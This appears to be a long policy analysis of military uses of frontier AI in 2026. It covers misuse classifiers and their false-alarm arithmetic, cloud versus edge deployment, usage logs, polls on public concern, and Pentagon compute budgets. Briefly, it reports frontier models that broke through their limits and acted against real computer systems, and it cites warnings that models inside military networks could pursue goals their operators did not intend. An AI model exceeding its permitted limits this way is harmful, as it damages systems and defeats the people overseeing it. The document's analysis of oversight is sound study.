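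Scoring works best when the wording of a request reveals its purpose, as with a request for instructions to make a nerve agent, but many military requests look ordinary. Suppose someone uploads 400 aerial photographs from Monday and 400 from Wednesday, and asks for a list of every vehicle that appears in both sets, with its position on each day. After a flood, a rescue team could use the list to work out which cars have moved, and therefore which roads are open. In a war, a targeting cell could use it to follow fuel trucks to a hidden missile launcher. Flooded streets in the photographs would suggest a rescue, but pickup trucks on a dry road could fit either use.

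The second purpose may be more likely on a military network, but that does not make the request forbidden. Even the two limits that Anthropic defended in February allowed targeting when a person makes the final decision. They ruled out an attack without that decision, and such an attack would take place after the model had finished its answer. Field's source said that a classifier could not determine whether anyone had reviewed a decision to strike, or whether a request to summarize one American's social media posts was a single inquiry or part of a mass surveillance program.

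The software around the model could supply some of the missing facts. A platform like Maven might attach the user's unit, the task and the approving officer's name to each request, and a filter could then block any request that lacked them. The filter would check only what the Pentagon declared, which may differ from what it does, but a false declaration would still leave a record that names an approving officer.

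### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when prohibited requests are rare. In a hypothetical example, users send 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are prohibited. The classifier catches 95 percent of the prohibited requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, so it flags 950 prohibited requests and 9,990 permitted ones.

- Correct alarms: 0.95 × 1,000 = 950
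- False alarms: 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990
- All alarms: 950 + 9,990 = 10,940

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms, or about 9 percent, are correct, and 50 prohibited requests get through unnoticed. In general, if p is the share of requests that are prohibited, s the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of permitted requests that it wrongly flags, then:

share of alarms that are correct = ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)

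The result depends heavily on p and f, as the other rows in this table show.

| Prohibited, per million | Caught | Permitted requests wrongly flagged | Total alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 1% | 10,940 | 9% |
| 100 | 95% | 1% | 10,094 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 1,949 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 0.1% | 1,699 | 41% |

Achieving the results in the third row requires a better classifier. Only raising the threshold on the existing one is more likely to produce something like the fourth row, where false alarms fall by 90% but the classifier misses 300 prohibited requests.

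Someone then has to decide what happens when the classifier flags a request. If flagged requests are blocked, the classifier in the original example stops 9,990 legitimate requests, some of them perhaps in the middle of an operation, which is what the Pentagon says it fears. If a person spends five minutes reviewing each flagged request instead, the reviews take more than 900 hours. On GenAI.mil, where staff wrote tens of millions of prompts in six months, a million requests could arrive in under ten days. Reviewers on a classified network would also need clearances and enough knowledge of the operation to judge what they were reading.

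Reviewing requests in groups would work better than judging them one at a time. An office that sends 100 permitted requests will trigger the filter about once, whereas an office that sends 100 prohibited ones will trigger it about 95 times. In practice, false alarms can cluster, and a unit that studies drone footage all day might trigger the filter constantly with permitted work. But a reviewer who can see that unit's history would soon learn to recognize these false alarms.

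### Why cloud-only deployment does not keep a model out of a strike

CSIS describes the link to a human operator as the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems, since jamming, terrain or distance can cut it. A drone in combat therefore cannot count on a connection, and anything that has to work without one must run on board. CSIS's *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security* gives speed as another reason to process data on the device, which then does not have to wait for a distant server.

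Frontier models are too large for edge devices, and a Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that they are also too slow. OpenAI therefore gives up little today by promising to keep its models off these devices, though the promise could matter more if engineers shrink the models. The promise covers only what OpenAI supplies under this agreement, not the open model that its partners named in the Pentagon's drone contest.

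Drones in Ukraine often combine onboard and cloud computing, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. A small vision model on a cheap onboard computer judges whether an object is a target, and everything else happens in the cloud. Suppose a frontier model in a data center reads a week of reports at midnight, ranks 30 sites and drafts orders for a group of drones to search a certain valley for a certain type of truck. An officer skims the orders and sends them. At two o'clock the drones lose their connection. Half an hour later the vision model on one of them finds a match, and the drone attacks. The frontier model never ran on the drone, but it had picked the valley and the type of truck more than two hours earlier, so a few seconds' delay in reaching the data center didn't matter.

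The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic's killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon* reports that, before OpenAI signed, someone in Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon suggested settling the argument over autonomous weapons with a promise to keep Claude in the cloud. Anthropic was not satisfied. It reasoned that battlefield networks can connect drones to data centers, and that the military will always want as much connection as it can get. OpenAI says its cloud deployment could not power fully autonomous weapons because they "would require edge deployment". Anthropic's technical argument is stronger, because only a drone that has to fight without a signal needs edge deployment.

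Bloomberg Government notes that cloud networks could run automated decision-making but are easier to control or cut off if something goes wrong. Every request to a cloud-only model passes through a few data centers, where a classifier can score it and a log can record it. That would be much harder with copies on thousands of separate devices. But keeping a model in the cloud does not limit surveillance, because analyzing data on millions of people practically requires a data center anyway, as Field's source pointed out.

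A supplier may not have the power to cut off its own system. According to *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026), Anthropic lacks that power and can deliver a new version of Claude only if both the government and its cloud provider approve. The Pentagon said it was working with cloud companies to ensure that Anthropic could not make changes on its own.

### Cleared staff and usage logs

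An engineer at a military headquarters can ask an officer what a list of vehicles is for, which no classifier can do. How much OpenAI's cleared engineers and safety researchers learn depends on the Pentagon, because a clearance makes someone eligible to receive secrets but does not give them access to every operation. The engineers are also there to make the system useful, so they need to stay on good terms with the officers they might have to question.

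If an engineer with a security clearance discovered a violation, they could not lawfully describe a secret operation to an executive who lacked the right clearance, even if that executive had to decide what the company should do. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, but that is a drastic response to a single misuse, and the company would first have to hear about it. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions", so an engineer who objects to a strike presumably has no power to stop it.

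Logs cannot prevent misuse, but they preserve the sequence of events, which a classifier scoring one request at a time does not capture. A good log would record who asked, what the model answered and where the answer went next. It could show that an office had requested profiles of 40,000 Americans one after another, or whether Claude had summarized a report about the school in Minab. Anthropic could not read the log, but Congress or the Pentagon's inspector general could arrange for cleared investigators to read it. The Pentagon could also give a supplier totals, such as how many alarms Pentagon reviewers had confirmed, without revealing any operation.

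Some limits are easier to build into the platform than into the model. Axios reported that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, so that the person approving an attack has at least a few seconds to think. A programmer could enforce this exactly by disabling the approval button for five seconds. The platform's maker and the Pentagon control that button, not the company that trained the model. But five seconds is too short to open a source document, let alone check it. A log of which documents the officer opened, and for how long, would be better evidence that a person had made the decision.

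## How public debate describes the risk, and whether it matches the systems

Public debate about military AI mixes at least five dangers, which involve quite different systems. The safeguards people ask for depend on the danger they have in mind. Someone who fears a drone that finds and attacks targets on its own will want a person to approve every attack. That rule does nothing to stop a model from helping an amateur grow a pathogen, or an officer from approving, in good faith, a target list based on old data.

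### Five dangers and who warns of them

The oldest worry is about weapons that choose their own targets. Human Rights Watch and other campaigners for a treaty on these weapons have warned of "killer robots" for more than a decade. Anthropic raised a similar concern when it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare.

American presidents have talked more about a race with China. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) quotes President Trump's statement that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". It also reports that President Biden wanted to keep the technology from adversaries who might use it for cyberattacks or to strengthen their armies. Some industry leaders promote this description too. Leicht's 2025 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* discusses the *Superintelligence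 Strategy*, which proposes something like mutually assured destruction for advanced AI. Alexandr Wang co-wrote that strategy while running Scale AI, which had recently won a major military contract. Leicht argues that AI's move into national security was not inevitable. Wang's commercial interest gives readers good reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't make the strategy wrong.

AI safety groups and many officials warn of misuse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) lists large-scale cyber operations and the spread of chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons among the dangers. In this description the attacker is usually an outsider, such as a terrorist group or a hostile state, and the American military appears as a defender.

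Civil-liberties groups worry about the American military itself. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) warns of growing risks to soldiers and civilians as the Pentagon rushes to adopt commercial AI, and also covers the use of location records to spy on Americans. Such critics often discuss surveillance and faulty targeting advice together, because both depend on software that draws conclusions about people from large amounts of data.

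The Pentagon and its supporters warn of private companies holding power over the armed forces. *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, argues that Anthropic itself supplied this argument. The company had helped make the case that frontier AI is powerful enough to need controls like those that stop the spread of weapons, and officials could answer that nobody should leave such a technology to a private firm. This account explains the politics better than it explains the legal ruling. The appeals court that upheld the supply-chain designation relied on the risk that Claude would refuse to cooperate during an operation, which would be a problem with a much weaker model too.

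Specialists also warn that a model inside a military network might pursue goals its operators did not intend. CNAS (2026), a Washington defense think tank, distinguishes this risk from sabotage by an adversary, because unintended goals can emerge from ordinary training and the problem may get worse as models improve.

### What polls and media studies have measured

Nobody appears to have counted how often each description turns up in news coverage or official speeches. The closest study is *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of general AI coverage in three leading American dailies. It found that the coverage was cautious and focused more on everyday uses and current effects than on speculative futures. The tone was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. If reporting on military AI follows the same pattern, which appears to be untested, newspapers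 focus less on science fiction than their critics assume.

Polls offer more information, and Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) is especially useful because it asked the same people about several dangers. The firm surveyed 1,976 adults online for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, on February 25, two days before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic. The table gives the share who were "very concerned" about each danger.

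| Danger | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation or manipulation of public opinion | 56% | 62% | 54% |
| Weapons that select and fire on targets without a person | 54% | 63% | 49% |
| Secret monitoring of people's online activity | 54% | 60% | 52% |
| Military errors with nobody there to intervene | 54% | 61% | 51% |
| Government mass surveillance of Americans | 53% | 59% | 48% |
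| Other nations using military AI against the US | 53% | 55% | 55% |

The overall figures are nearly tied given the two-point margin of error, so the public does not seem to rank any one danger above the others. The parties differ most on autonomous weapons and not at all on foreign military AI. The poll did not list biological or cyber attacks, so it did not measure how the public ranks them.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners between April and July, 87 percent of whom had worked for the US government. Asked for the three greatest AI threats to national security, 72 percent included hostile misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, and 51 percent included automated disinformation, the next most common answer. But when asked about warfare, respondents ranked a different risk first,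 that AI would speed up decisions until human commanders could not keep up.

The survey probably overrepresents people who already consider AI dangerous. The Institute for Security and Technology ran it and recruited participants through professional networks, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, paid for it.

Wording matters just as much in polls of the public. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) asked 2,200 adults in March whether lethal decisions should involve "meaningful human judgment" and not "be left entirely" to AI. Three-quarters agreed, but few people would probably defend the opposite view. Answers varied more when Gallup asked in 2025 about developing autonomous weapons, and when Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 adults by telephone about target selection.

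| Poll | What it asked about | In favor | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Developing AI-enabled weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Morning Consult, February 2026 | Developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons | 21% | 62% |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, March 2026 | Letting AI weapons decide on their own to take a life | 29% | 57% |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | The military using AI to select targets | 36% | 51% |

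The 62 percent includes 49 percent who would research such weapons without deploying them and 13 percent who oppose even research. Quinnipiac's question is the closest to what the military reportedly does with Claude, but it does not specify whether an officer approves the target. One respondent may have pictured a drone acting alone while another pictured an analyst with a ranked list, and the poll would count their answers the same way.

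In Gallup's poll, support for AI-enabled weapons rose from 39 to 53 percent if other countries built them first. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) notes that this echoes how defense officials present the competition, although the poll asked about "another country" and the headline changed this to China. Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 36 percent of Americans thought China was ahead in AI, while 12 percent thought the United States was. Only 43 percent considered American leadership extremely or very important, but that question was about AI in general.

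Most polls went against the Pentagon on whether AI companies should be able to restrict military use of their tools. YouGov (2026) found that 44 percent of Americans thought they should, while 25 percent thought the military should use the tools as it wants. Republicans leaned the other way, 47 to 24 percent. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), a survey of 1,541 registered voters, found that nearly half sided with Anthropic over Defense Secretary Hegseth. But only 14 percent of people told Morning Consult that they trusted AI companies most to make decisions about AI, the same share as chose the military, while 22 percent chose an independent review board. More than half had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

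### The argument of *Mind the Gap*

Khlaaf and colleagues argued in 2024 that fear of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was drawing attention away from the military's current use of AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR). That fear led policymakers to rules about large models, such as requirements to report the biggest training runs and protect the weights. ISTAR work relies more on information about people and places than on scientific knowledge.

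The paper also questions whether the rules would achieve their aims. Compute is a weak measure of ability, and guarding the weights does not fully protect a model. An attacker can sometimes reconstruct training data, or part of the model, by sending the model many questions and studying the answers.

Khlaaf and colleagues are mainly concerned about the personal data in commercial models' training sets. They propose removing it and limiting what data brokers may pass to intelligence agencies. They also want developers to document where a military model's data and labor came from.

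Events since 2024 support the proposal on brokers more than the one on training data. Maven draws on satellite feeds and intelligence databases, and an analyst who wants to rank phones by their movements can buy the records and load them into the system. Removing personal details from training data would protect people from what a model memorizes, but a model trained without them could still analyze Maven's sources and rank phones using data that users supply.

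The paper's main example of harm is also an imperfect fit, because it concerns Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, Israeli systems that contributed to civilian deaths in Gaza but are not foundation models. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the systems as a precedent. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), by Khlaaf and Myers West, gives a more direct example. It describes Israeli forces using foundation models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, with errors, as part of identifying targets. Such models are known to be weak in Arabic. A model used this way doesn't choose whom to attack, but its mistranslations can enter a targeting program as fact.

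The AI Now Institute's *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* announcement argues that an unproven arms race and speculation about human extinction have served to justify fielding military AI quickly. There is good evidence for the claim about the arms race, since Hegseth told the Pentagon in his January 2026 strategy that moving too slowly was more dangerous than imperfect alignment. The claim about extinction is weaker, because Anthropic's fears about unreliable AI led it to refuse a military use that the Pentagon wanted.

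Later work has mostly built on *Mind the Gap*. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) treats the military use of AI as the result of decisions about funding, licensing and partnerships, and proposes giving review bodies a binding veto over those decisions. The paper supports its argument with a mathematical model, but the model illustrates the argument without testing it because its inputs are assumptions.

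Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, agree that compute thresholds miss the danger, but they think the mistake is the fixation on language models. They point to Ukrainian drones that run vision models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on computers about 14 times less powerful than a leading data-center chip. No rule about frontier models would affect these drones or the labeled images that someone in China has published for training software to find the radars and missile launchers on American destroyers.

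Gupta and Reddie want governments to define "AI weaponization" before regulating it. Their definition covers using a system to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, or to gain an asymmetric advantage in a conflict, as well as having the "objective immediate capability" to do so. A model that can write working exploits for unknown software flaws would count as weaponized whatever its developer intended. Claude Mythos would presumably qualify, even if a bank were using it to repair its own servers. The definition also covers anything that "materially" helps cause such effects, which could include a program that schedules fuel deliveries. The definition corrects the focus on model size, but it would need a narrower list of effects before officials could apply it.

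A stronger objection to *Mind the Gap*, which none of these papers makes, is that a hypothetical danger can still deserve the most attention if the harm would be large enough. An engineered pandemic, for example, could kill far more people than a mistaken air strike. Cyber misuse is also no longer hypothetical. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe several incidents in July and August 2026 in which frontier models broke through their limits and acted against real computer systems. These incidents don't refute *Mind the Gap*, because cyberattacks are not among the four kinds of weapon it criticized others for dwelling on. But its case that ISTAR was neglected is stronger than any suggestion that the other fears were a distraction.

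### The descriptions beside the record

| Description | System it implies | System on record | Where they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | A machine that picks and attacks targets alone | Russian drones with small vision models; Claude inside Maven, where people approve strikes | Fits some drones, but no known use of a frontier model |
| Arms race with China | Rival armies fielding ever stronger models | A rapid American rollout; little public detail on Chinese use | Fits official policy on the American side |
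| Biological attack | A model that coaches an amateur | Safety rules and tests, with no known attack | Still a forecast |
| Cyberattack | A model that finds and exploits flaws | Claude Mythos; the incidents of summer 2026 | Close |
| Faulty targeting advice | Software that recommends the wrong site | Maven, which listed the Minab school from an outdated label | Close, though Claude's part is unknown |
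| Surveillance of Americans | A model that searches everyone's records | A contract dispute over such use, and data for sale | The means exist; no public case with a frontier model |
| Company power over the military | A supplier that can change or stop a model in wartime | Claude, which Anthropic could not alter on classified networks; OpenAI's own filters | Poor for Anthropic, better for OpenAI |
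| Models with unintended goals | An unreliable agent inside a military network | Incidents outside military networks | Not documented in military use |

The arms race row is the hardest to judge because it describes a relationship between countries, so evidence about any single system can't confirm it. Drinkall notes that China has made AI in military planning a national priority, which shows intent but not what Chinese officers use. One respondent to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suspected that the decisive contest was over whose models other countries adopt for their armies and public services. A country could win that contest without having the strongest model.

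Concern about company power covers two separate fears. The Pentagon feared that a supplier would withhold its product. Many of the practitioners in the same survey feared that the government lacked enough technical staff to check what eager suppliers told it, and one complained of "exorbitant prices". The Pentagon replaced Claude within months, which suggests that it does not depend on any one company. It still depends on the few companies that can build such models, and on what those companies say about how the models behave.

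### Does "killer robot" describe these systems?

Some critics think the phrase misses what language models do. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that people should name the particular system and drop the word "AI" wherever they can. It sorts military AI into decision support, weapons, support for operations, and bureaucratic work, and shows that an objection to one often fails against another. For example, deference to software is a danger when an analyst reads a recommendation, but it hardly applies to a drone that has lost contact with its operator, where the worry is what the drone will do on its own. A system that forecasts demand for spare parts raises neither problem in that form.

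In Morning Consult's poll, 79 percent of adults agreed that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. A human probably did approve the strike on the school in Minab. A ban on killer robots would not have corrected the outdated label in the database or taken the site off the target list.

Other people think the phrase is becoming accurate. The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia in July appear to have chosen their own targets, and many more drones now carry some kind of AI. A field study by a CSIS researcher, summarized in AI World (2026), found that AI guidance raised the share of Ukrainian drones that successfully engaged their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. Ukraine planned for half the drones it bought in 2025 to have such guidance, up from less than 0.5 percent.

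In most of these drones, however, a person picks the target and the software flies only the last 100 to 1,000 meters. At 100 kilometers an hour, that takes about 4 to 36 seconds. Under the Pentagon's directive, such a weapon is semi-autonomous, like a guided missile. The high success rate also doesn't show that drones are good at choosing targets, because finding a target is harder than staying locked on to it.

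Military writers confuse these categories too. *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare* (2026) criticizes briefings and plans that conflate "automatic", "remote" and "autonomous". It was published by the Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the Pentagon's university. A mine that explodes when a ship touches it is automatic. A drone that a pilot flies by video is remote, and one that selects a propane tank by itself is autonomous. All three are dangerous, but only the autonomous drone fits the popular idea of a killer robot.

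Science fiction misleads about the cause of the danger. Films often show a machine that turns on its makers, but as far as anyone knows, the drone that attacked a gas station in Zaporizhzhia did what its makers intended. *Weaponized AI Narratives* (2026) compares fictional accounts of armed AI with real weapons, and treats fiction as a way of modeling how people might lose control.

The term "killer robot" fits a small but growing class of drones, but it is a poor description of language models such as Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini. A system could combine the two, with a language model planning a mission and a drone completing it without a signal, though no attack by such a system is publicly known.

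### The claim that AI is a tool and not a weapon

Albergotti wrote in February 2026 that "AI is not a weapon itself. It's a tool." Because a language model is general software that can contribute to an operation in many ways, outsiders often cannot tell what it did, and Albergotti thinks this uncertainty makes it seem more frightening than it is. Albergotti also argues that no developer could guarantee that nobody would misuse such a product, even with full control over the rules. On this view, officers should decide how to use it because they, rather than the developer, will answer for the outcome of a battle.

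The first part is right about the model. The same model can shorten a supply contract or rank proposed targets, and it would be odd to call it a weapon when it is editing a contract. Wood and colleagues quote the defense analyst Paul Scharre, who compares AI to electricity. People don't ask whether electricity is lawful in war, but engineers do test the radar it powers. An army that connects a model to target lists has likewise built a larger system that should be tested in its own right, even if the model is only a tool.

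The label also matters in practice because software that counts as a tool is exempt from the Pentagon's reviews of autonomous weapons, however much it influences a strike. An error in a tool can still kill people, as when an artillery computer gives a wrong number and the shell lands on a village.

Accountability is the weakest part of the argument. It makes sense to leave decisions to officers who can be held responsible, provided they can check the software's output and someone finds out when they fail. The public still does not know who approved the Minab strike. No supplier can prevent every misuse of its products, but governments still require chemical companies to keep records and refuse certain customers.

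Some of the practitioners in Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey reject "tool" for a different reason. They want the government to treat AI as a "strategic environment" that changes deterrence and shortens the time for decisions, whether or not an army chooses to buy it. This warning is useful to planners who assume that AI matters only once it appears in the budget. It is less useful to anyone who has to inspect a system, because an environment has no manufacturer or test score and can't be switched off.

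### "National security" and "decision advantage"

Developers and officials can be as vague as campaigners. After the July 2025 agreements, DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon how it had checked that the four companies' models were trustworthy. An official replied that the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas", mentioned "risk management practices", and declined to elaborate. In a statement quoted by The Intercept, Google promised to help the Pentagon "address defense challenges". OpenAI told the same site that its tools support "legitimate national security work" and gave the example of cyber defense, which is among the least controversial uses.

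"Decision advantage", a phrase in the title of the Pentagon's 2023 strategy for adopting AI, means making better decisions than an opponent, sooner. In one imaginary system, a model drafts fuel orders and a supply clerk signs them. In another, a model ranks buildings to bomb and an officer has two minutes to approve each one. Both systems serve national security and could provide decision advantage. A reader would need to know the task, the user, the data and how much time the person has to disagree to tell them apart.

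When officials don't say what the military will use a model for, other people fill in the details. Drinkall's list of military AI programs describes the July 2025 agreements as covering planning and targeting, although the Pentagon's announcement named no missions. Drinkall may well be right, but readers could picture anything from travel forms to air strikes, depending on which of the two sources they saw. Vendors' claims can spread in the same way, and Wood and colleagues observe that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without examining it.

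Secrecy explains some of the vagueness, since a detailed description of a targeting system would help an enemy, but it doesn't explain all of it. Jack Shanahan told DefenseScoop that when he ran the Pentagon's AI center, he withheld sensitive details but made a point of talking about testing because he felt he owed the public that much. He thought the official could simply have said that the Pentagon would work with the companies to test their models.

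## How military justifications shape requests for money and computing power

Vague phrases such as "decision advantage" matter more when the Pentagon uses them to ask for money, because nobody can judge how much is needed without knowing what it is for. In January 2026 the Pentagon promised "substantial resources" for AI computing. In April it asked Congress for $46 billion to build the infrastructure, without publishing how many chips it would buy or what work they would do. Congress had not provided the money by early December, mostly for reasons that had little to do with AI.

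### From one paragraph to $46 billion

The Department of War's AI strategy, issued on January 9, 2026, deals with compute in one paragraph. Defense Secretary Hegseth promised to expand the military's "access to AI compute infrastructure, from datacenters to the edge", to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars in private investment in American AI, and to help set standards for secure data centers. He named no workload or quantity. A six-page memorandum can reasonably leave the sums to the budget. But Hegseth also ordered the CDAO to measure how much people use AI systems and how much the systems help their missions, and wrote that future funding would depend mainly on those measurements.

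The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requested money for what the Pentagon had promised in January, but the aim had changed. The Pentagon had first wanted access to computing power, which it could have rented, but by April it wanted infrastructure that the government owns. It argued that it was inefficient and unsustainable for separate offices to buy clusters of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, as they needed them. The money would pay for regional computing centers in the United States and abroad, a "strategic training core", and containers of computers for use in the field, though some of it would go to facilities that contractors own and run.

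Reporters gave different totals for this plan because the Pentagon split it across three budget lines. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* covered the largest, and Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* covered the smallest.

| Budget line | Account | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI Arsenal initiative | Procurement, Office of the Secretary | $29.5 billion |
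| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | Procurement, Defense Information Systems Agency | $4.2 billion |
| Operations | Operation and maintenance, Defense Information Systems Agency | $12.3 billion |
| Total | | $46.0 billion |

The Department of War's *Overview* (2026) uses "AI Arsenal" for the whole $46 billion, while DefenseScoop uses it for only the $29.5 billion. Defence Blog noted that the procurement tables did not identify an agency to run the $4.2 billion line, but the comptroller's spreadsheet assigns it to the Defense Information Systems Agency, which operates the Pentagon's networks. The $12.3 billion for operations has received less attention, although it is more than a quarter of the total. It presumably covers expenses such as electricity, staff and rented capacity, but the published request does not break it down.

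The Pentagon requested all $46 billion as mandatory funding, which here means money it hoped to get through a separate reconciliation bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. None of the money was in the regular bill for discretionary funding, which the appropriations committees vote on each year. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists AI among several administration priorities for which the Pentagon sought mandatory funds. Jay Hurst, the Pentagon's comptroller, similarly put "AI and data infrastructure" in a category called "presidential priorities" in the Department of War's *Honorable Jay Hurst and Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney Hold Press Briefing*.

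In the spreadsheet behind the mandatory request, the Pentagon listed quantities for Patriot interceptors (1,429), Tomahawk missiles (685) and fireboats (five), but left the quantity column blank for all three AI infrastructure lines. A member of Congress can divide the $272.5 million for fireboats by five, find that each would cost $54.5 million, and ask why. Without quantities, they can't calculate a unit cost for the AI infrastructure.

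Secrecy doesn't obviously explain the blanks. Several entries, including $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", carry a note that details are available at a higher classification, but the $46 billion entry does not. According to budget papers quoted by DefenseScoop, the Pentagon would build hardened data centers, approved for handling intelligence, at several sites and fill them with an "initial fleet" of GPUs and supercomputers. When DefenseScoop asked about the timeline and vision, an official cited the White House's AI Action Plan and said the infrastructure would support AI across the federal government. That purpose is much broader than a military one, which makes the right size even harder to determine.

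The Pentagon gave more detail about a much smaller request, for $500 million more for the Pace-Setting Projects in Hegseth's strategy. It listed the work as cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance.

### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

The request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields drones, grew even faster. The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027, about 243 times the group's $225 million in 2026. That comparison exaggerates the growth, because $53.6 billion of the request was mandatory money for several years of work. The other $1 billion or so was discretionary.

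The mandatory part covers much more than attack drones. The Pentagon divided it into $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems, $14.4 billion to defend more than 250 sites against enemy drones, $13.5 billion for logistics, $4.5 billion for software that lets machines work together, and $4.3 billion for people, exercises and upkeep. This breakdown is more informative than the AI request, though it doesn't include the number of drones. The Pentagon put all $53.6 billion in one research line for prototypes, even though nearly a third of it was for purchases.

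The software includes "intent-based tasking", the same idea as in the drone contest that OpenAI's partners entered, so a language model might be useful for it. But the request does not specify what kind of AI the Pentagon intends to use, so the $4.5 billion can't be counted as spending on frontier models.

Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, questioned the increase at a hearing on May 19. She said the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions faster than Directive 3000.09 was designed to handle. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes Emil Michael's reply that the directive "absolutely needs updating". So the Pentagon was asking for money for these weapons while agreeing that its rules for them were out of date.

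### How much computing a stated workload needs

A rough calculation shows why the missing workload matters. Suppose 1.3 million people use a chatbot every working day, and each uses 20,000 tokens, or about 15,000 words of questions, documents and answers. This is a high estimate, since GenAI.mil's users averaged only a few prompts a week.

Suppose also that the model uses 100 billion (10¹¹) of its parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, each token needs 2×10¹¹ FLOP. A good AI chip, or accelerator, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, but might average 30 percent of that.

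- Tokens per day: 1,300,000 × 20,000 = 2.6×10¹⁰
- FLOP per day: 2.6×10¹⁰ × 2×10¹¹ = 5.2×10²¹
- FLOP one chip performs in a day: 0.3 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 2.6×10¹⁹
- Chips needed: 5.2×10²¹ ÷ 2.6×10¹⁹ ≈ 200

At $50,000 each, 200 chips cost $10 million. The $29.5 billion for the AI Arsenal would buy 590,000 chips at that price if all of it were spent on chips. Buildings, cooling and networks would take a large share, but even half the money would buy nearly 300,000.

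The figure of 200 is too low for a real system. If everyone works during the same eight hours, the Pentagon needs three times as many chips. Chips are often much less efficient at generating answers than at processing documents, so an average of 5 percent of peak might be more realistic than 30. That would multiply the number by six. Doubling the result allows for breakdowns and for separate networks, because a chip on a secret network can't take over work from an unclassified network. With all three allowances, the chatbot needs about 7,200 chips, or roughly 1 percent of what the AI Arsenal could buy.

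Other kinds of work need far more.

| Workload | Chips | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million chatbot users, evenly spread | 200 | $10 million |
| The same users, with all three allowances | 7,200 | $360 million |
| Agents using 1,000 times as many tokens, evenly spread | 200,000 | $10 billion |
| Training a model with 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days | 430,000 | $21 billion |

An agent uses more tokens than a chatbot because it reads files, calls other programs and checks its own work, often for hours. If token use rose a thousandfold for all 1.3 million people, which would be extreme, their agents would need 7.2 million chips under the same three allowances, about 12 times as many as the AI Arsenal could buy. The training run in the last row is ten times the 2023 threshold for reporting to the US government, and few organizations have reason to attempt one that large.

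The Pentagon's request could therefore be about right, far too large or far too small. The "strategic training core" suggests that the Pentagon plans to train models as well as run them. However, it buys its best models already trained, and fine-tuning them takes little compute. Training a frontier model of its own would be a major change of policy, and Congress should be able to debate it openly.

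A request that Congress could check would list the tasks, how many people or agents would do each one, and how many tokens a typical task takes. It would also give the size of the models, any planned training runs, and how the computing power would be split between networks, and it would compare the cost of buying the chips with that of renting them. Most of these figures could be ranges. The Pentagon already counts users and prompts on its GenAI.mil chatbot, so it has at least that usage data.

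### Less money for software than for data centers

The AI request is part of a $58.5 billion total for AI and the networks that connect commanders with sensors and weapons. The Department of War's *Overview* lists $6.8 billion for building AI into the military's platforms and daily work, $2.3 billion for Maven and a related targeting network, and $2.2 billion for AI research. With the $46 billion for infrastructure, these add up to $57.3 billion, leaving $1.2 billion not itemized in the list.

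Infrastructure would take 79 percent of the total. Not all of the additional $11.3 billion is for software, and the imbalance matters because software creates most of the demand for chips. An official who cannot build an agent on GenAI.mil will not use the computing power that agent would need, however many chips the Pentagon owns. Someone also has to clean up the data, connect the model to it, and test the results.

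Building data centers takes longer than writing software, which is a reason to start the data centers first. But chips lose value quickly as better ones arrive. If the Pentagon installed 200,000 chips at $50,000 each and the software to use them came a year late, $10 billion of equipment would be nearly idle for much of its useful life.

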